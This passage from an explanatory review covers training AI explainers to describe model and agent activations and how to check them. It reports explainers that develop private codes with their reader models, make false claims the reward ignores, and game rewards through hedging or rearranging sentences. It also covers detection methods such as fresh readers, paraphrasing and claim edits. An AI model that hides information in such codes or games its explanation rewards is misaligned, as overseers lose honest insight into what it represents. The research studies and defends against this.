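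Yang and colleagues used three language models as readers but found their scores too noisy to use directly. So they trained another network to imitate the readers' scores on explanations that had led the readers to the right decision, and used its average output as the reward. This network could reward some good explanations that the readers had misjudged.

GPT-4o, which had not supplied the training rewards, served as the final reader. Its accuracy in predicting the decision was:

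| Explainer | StarCraft | Professional questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on example explanations | 0.582 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Rewarded directly by the readers | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.694 |
| Rewarded through the extra network | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.804 |
| The same, with stated decisions masked | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.768 |

The best competing training methods scored 0.722, 0.753 and 0.763. In a human evaluation on the mathematics questions, 45 people each judged three samples. They predicted the decision correctly 89% of the time with the new explanations, compared with 64% and 59% with explanations from two competing methods. About 60% of them found the new explanations the most logical.

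The improvements carried over to a new reader model and to human readers, so the explainer had not merely learned a code that only its training readers could understand. Masking the stated decision lowered accuracy by only two to four points, but this doesn't rule out leakage, because Yang and colleagues found that readers could usually work out a masked decision from the rest of the text, for example from a detailed calculation.

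The more important limitation is that the explainer is observation-only and never sees the agent's internal state. A high score shows that it can predict the agent from the context and argue persuasively for the prediction. In the published examples of professional questions, the target decision is also the correct answer, so an explainer could earn the reward by solving the problem. The main results don't include GPT-4o's accuracy without an explanation, so we can't tell from them how much the explanations improved it.

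Giving the explainer the agent's state as well would not solve this problem. False descriptions that predict the right action, such as those written for the grid agent with no memory of the key, would still earn the same reward as true ones.

### False claims that the reward ignores

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims. Dingeto took descriptions from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, had a language model replace one specific claim at a time with a false one, and recalculated the score. The original descriptions averaged 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

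The explainer would have earned nearly the same reward if 98% of its claims had been false, though this does not mean that they were. The test also misses some claims that matter, since it detected only 28% of topics that the activations were known to contain. But many of the details were probably not in the activations at all, because linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. The explainer supplied such details anyway, and the reward did little to discourage this.

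Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on artificial stories. Each story followed a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the object, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass. The description placed her at a market with a mirror, and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reader's prediction depended on these false words. The prediction also depended on a false activity in the description, although the model had not yet processed that part of the story.

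Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs, although nothing in the training encouraged them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their much larger autoencoders. The artificial stories used only a few dozen interchangeable words, which may make codes easier to learn. Descriptions of a grid agent would also use a small vocabulary, so a researcher working on one should take the risk seriously.

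### Checking the trained explainer

#### A fresh reader

A private code between the explainer and its reader should stop working with a different reader. Dingeto trained a second reader that had never seen the explainer's output. With this reader, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, which they would have lost if the second reader were simply worse.

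Denamganaï tried this with the published autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A reader received a description of an activation and had to tell the true account of the conversation from up to eight false versions, each with one or two details altered. The score was the reader's normalised gain over a control in which the description came from another conversation.

Qwen's own reader gained 17.8% from Qwen's descriptions and Gemma's reader gained 18.1%, so there was no sign of a private code. Gemma's own reader did 12 points better than Qwen's reader on Gemma's descriptions, which suggests that this pair shared some conventions. But when Denamganaï reworded the true account, neither reader gained significantly from Qwen's descriptions, so both had apparently responded to the account's original wording.

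A language model gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma from reading the descriptions, compared with more than 90% from reading the conversation itself. For Qwen, readers were much better at telling which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58% to 74%. The descriptions therefore conveyed the general subject but few of the details needed to reject a false account. Testing with a fresh reader can reveal a private code, but a description that doesn't use one can still be inaccurate.

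The fresh reader should come from another model family and should predict something the description is meant to explain, such as which room the grid agent will enter. If the training reader predicts the room correctly 95% of the time and fresh readers only 50%, the description contains information in a form that other readers can't use.

#### Paraphrasing before reading

If the explainer hides information in word order or unusual wording, a paraphrase should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the points and translated them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. Dingeto's tests on the Qwen autoencoder gave a similar picture:

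| Change to the description | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Synonyms | 83% |
| Function words masked | 85% |
| Words shuffled | 37% |
| Content words masked | 4% |

The score evidently depends more on meaning than on exact wording. But paraphrasing can't detect a code carried by the meaning itself. If the explainer always names the wrong room, a paraphrase might change "heading for the south room" to "on its way to the southern room", which is still wrong, and the trained reader may still work out the correct room. A paraphrase test should therefore be used in addition to a fresh reader.

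#### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's method can show which claims the reader uses. In the grid example, when the explainer names a room at random, changing the room has no effect on the trained reader. When the explainer always names the right room, or always the wrong one, changing it lowers the FVE from 0.72 to 0.64. Because the drop is the same in both cases, the researcher also needs to know whether the original claim was true. A false claim that affects the score suggests a code, while one that has no effect is probably invented.

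The edits need checking too. One model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent number of important claims about sevenfold. Another model made valid edits 99% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. A deceptive explainer could also choose false claims that lower the score less. Dingeto replaced true words with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least, which removed about 87% of the penalty from random false words.

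The researcher can also feed an edited description back into the agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" so that its details suited "mouse" instead. They used the reader to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, Claude changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld argue that such results show that a state affects behaviour, but not whether it is a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards some output.

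Changing "north" to "south" in the description should make the grid agent turn left at the junction. If the explainer and reader have swapped the room names, the agent would turn left after the opposite change, from "south" to "north", and this mismatch with the words' ordinary meanings would reveal their code.

### Training for truth

Directly rewarding true claims works only within limits. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as a judge to reward claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalise false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which are less likely to be judged false than specific claims. Using it for only the last 50 iterations made the descriptions substantially more accurate without much loss on most other tests. The reward covers only claims that the judge can check, so it can't directly improve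 claims about hidden reasoning.

Dingeto tried rewarding the explainer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The reward rose because the explainer rearranged its sentences, and an independent check found no improvement. Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the network under study. While the network is being trained, small linear classifiers have to predict chosen facts from its activations, which forces it to keep those facts in an easily readable form. A new explainer then learns to describe the activations.

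In the artificial stories, new explainers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44% to 46% of the words explainers reported were correct, compared with about 6% without RECAP. A separate classifier was better than the explainer at finding the chosen facts and could identify false claims about them. Dingeto therefore recommends having the explainer propose claims and a classifier verify them.

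For the grid agent, the researcher could add a classifier that predicts the key's room during training. This would make the room easy to describe, but it might give the agent a memory it wouldn't have had without the classifier. The descriptions would be true of the modified agent, so they wouldn't help a researcher who wants to know what the original agent had learned. RECAP also doesn't show whether the agent uses the information. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the stored content barely affected behaviour, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

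### Agents that don't process language

In Anthropic's method, the explainer and reader start as copies of the language model they describe. To describe a game-playing agent, both would have to start from a separate language model.

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this set-up in robotics. It trains a system called SALT to compress a robot's movements into short codes from which a vision-language model with fixed weights can recover the robot's instruction. Robot policies that used these codes succeeded in 71.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 42.7% when the codes were trained only to reconstruct the movements. The training changed the robot's representation instead of teaching an explainer to describe an existing one, so it is closer to RECAP than to an autoencoder. Still, the result shows that reconstruction alone can lose distinctions that matter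 in language.

To train an autoencoder for the grid agent, a researcher could connect its state to a language model through an adapter like the one Wu and colleagues used for robot plans. The simulator could supply the starting summaries, limited to facts that a probe can recover from the state. The reward could also compare actions instead of vectors. The policy would run on the reconstructed state, and the explainer's reward would be higher when the action probabilities matched the original ones. At the junction, getting the room wrong would then lower the score by far more than the 0.08 of FVE lost with a literal reader. A code that reversed the rooms would still receive the full reward, so the researcher would need a fresh reader here too.
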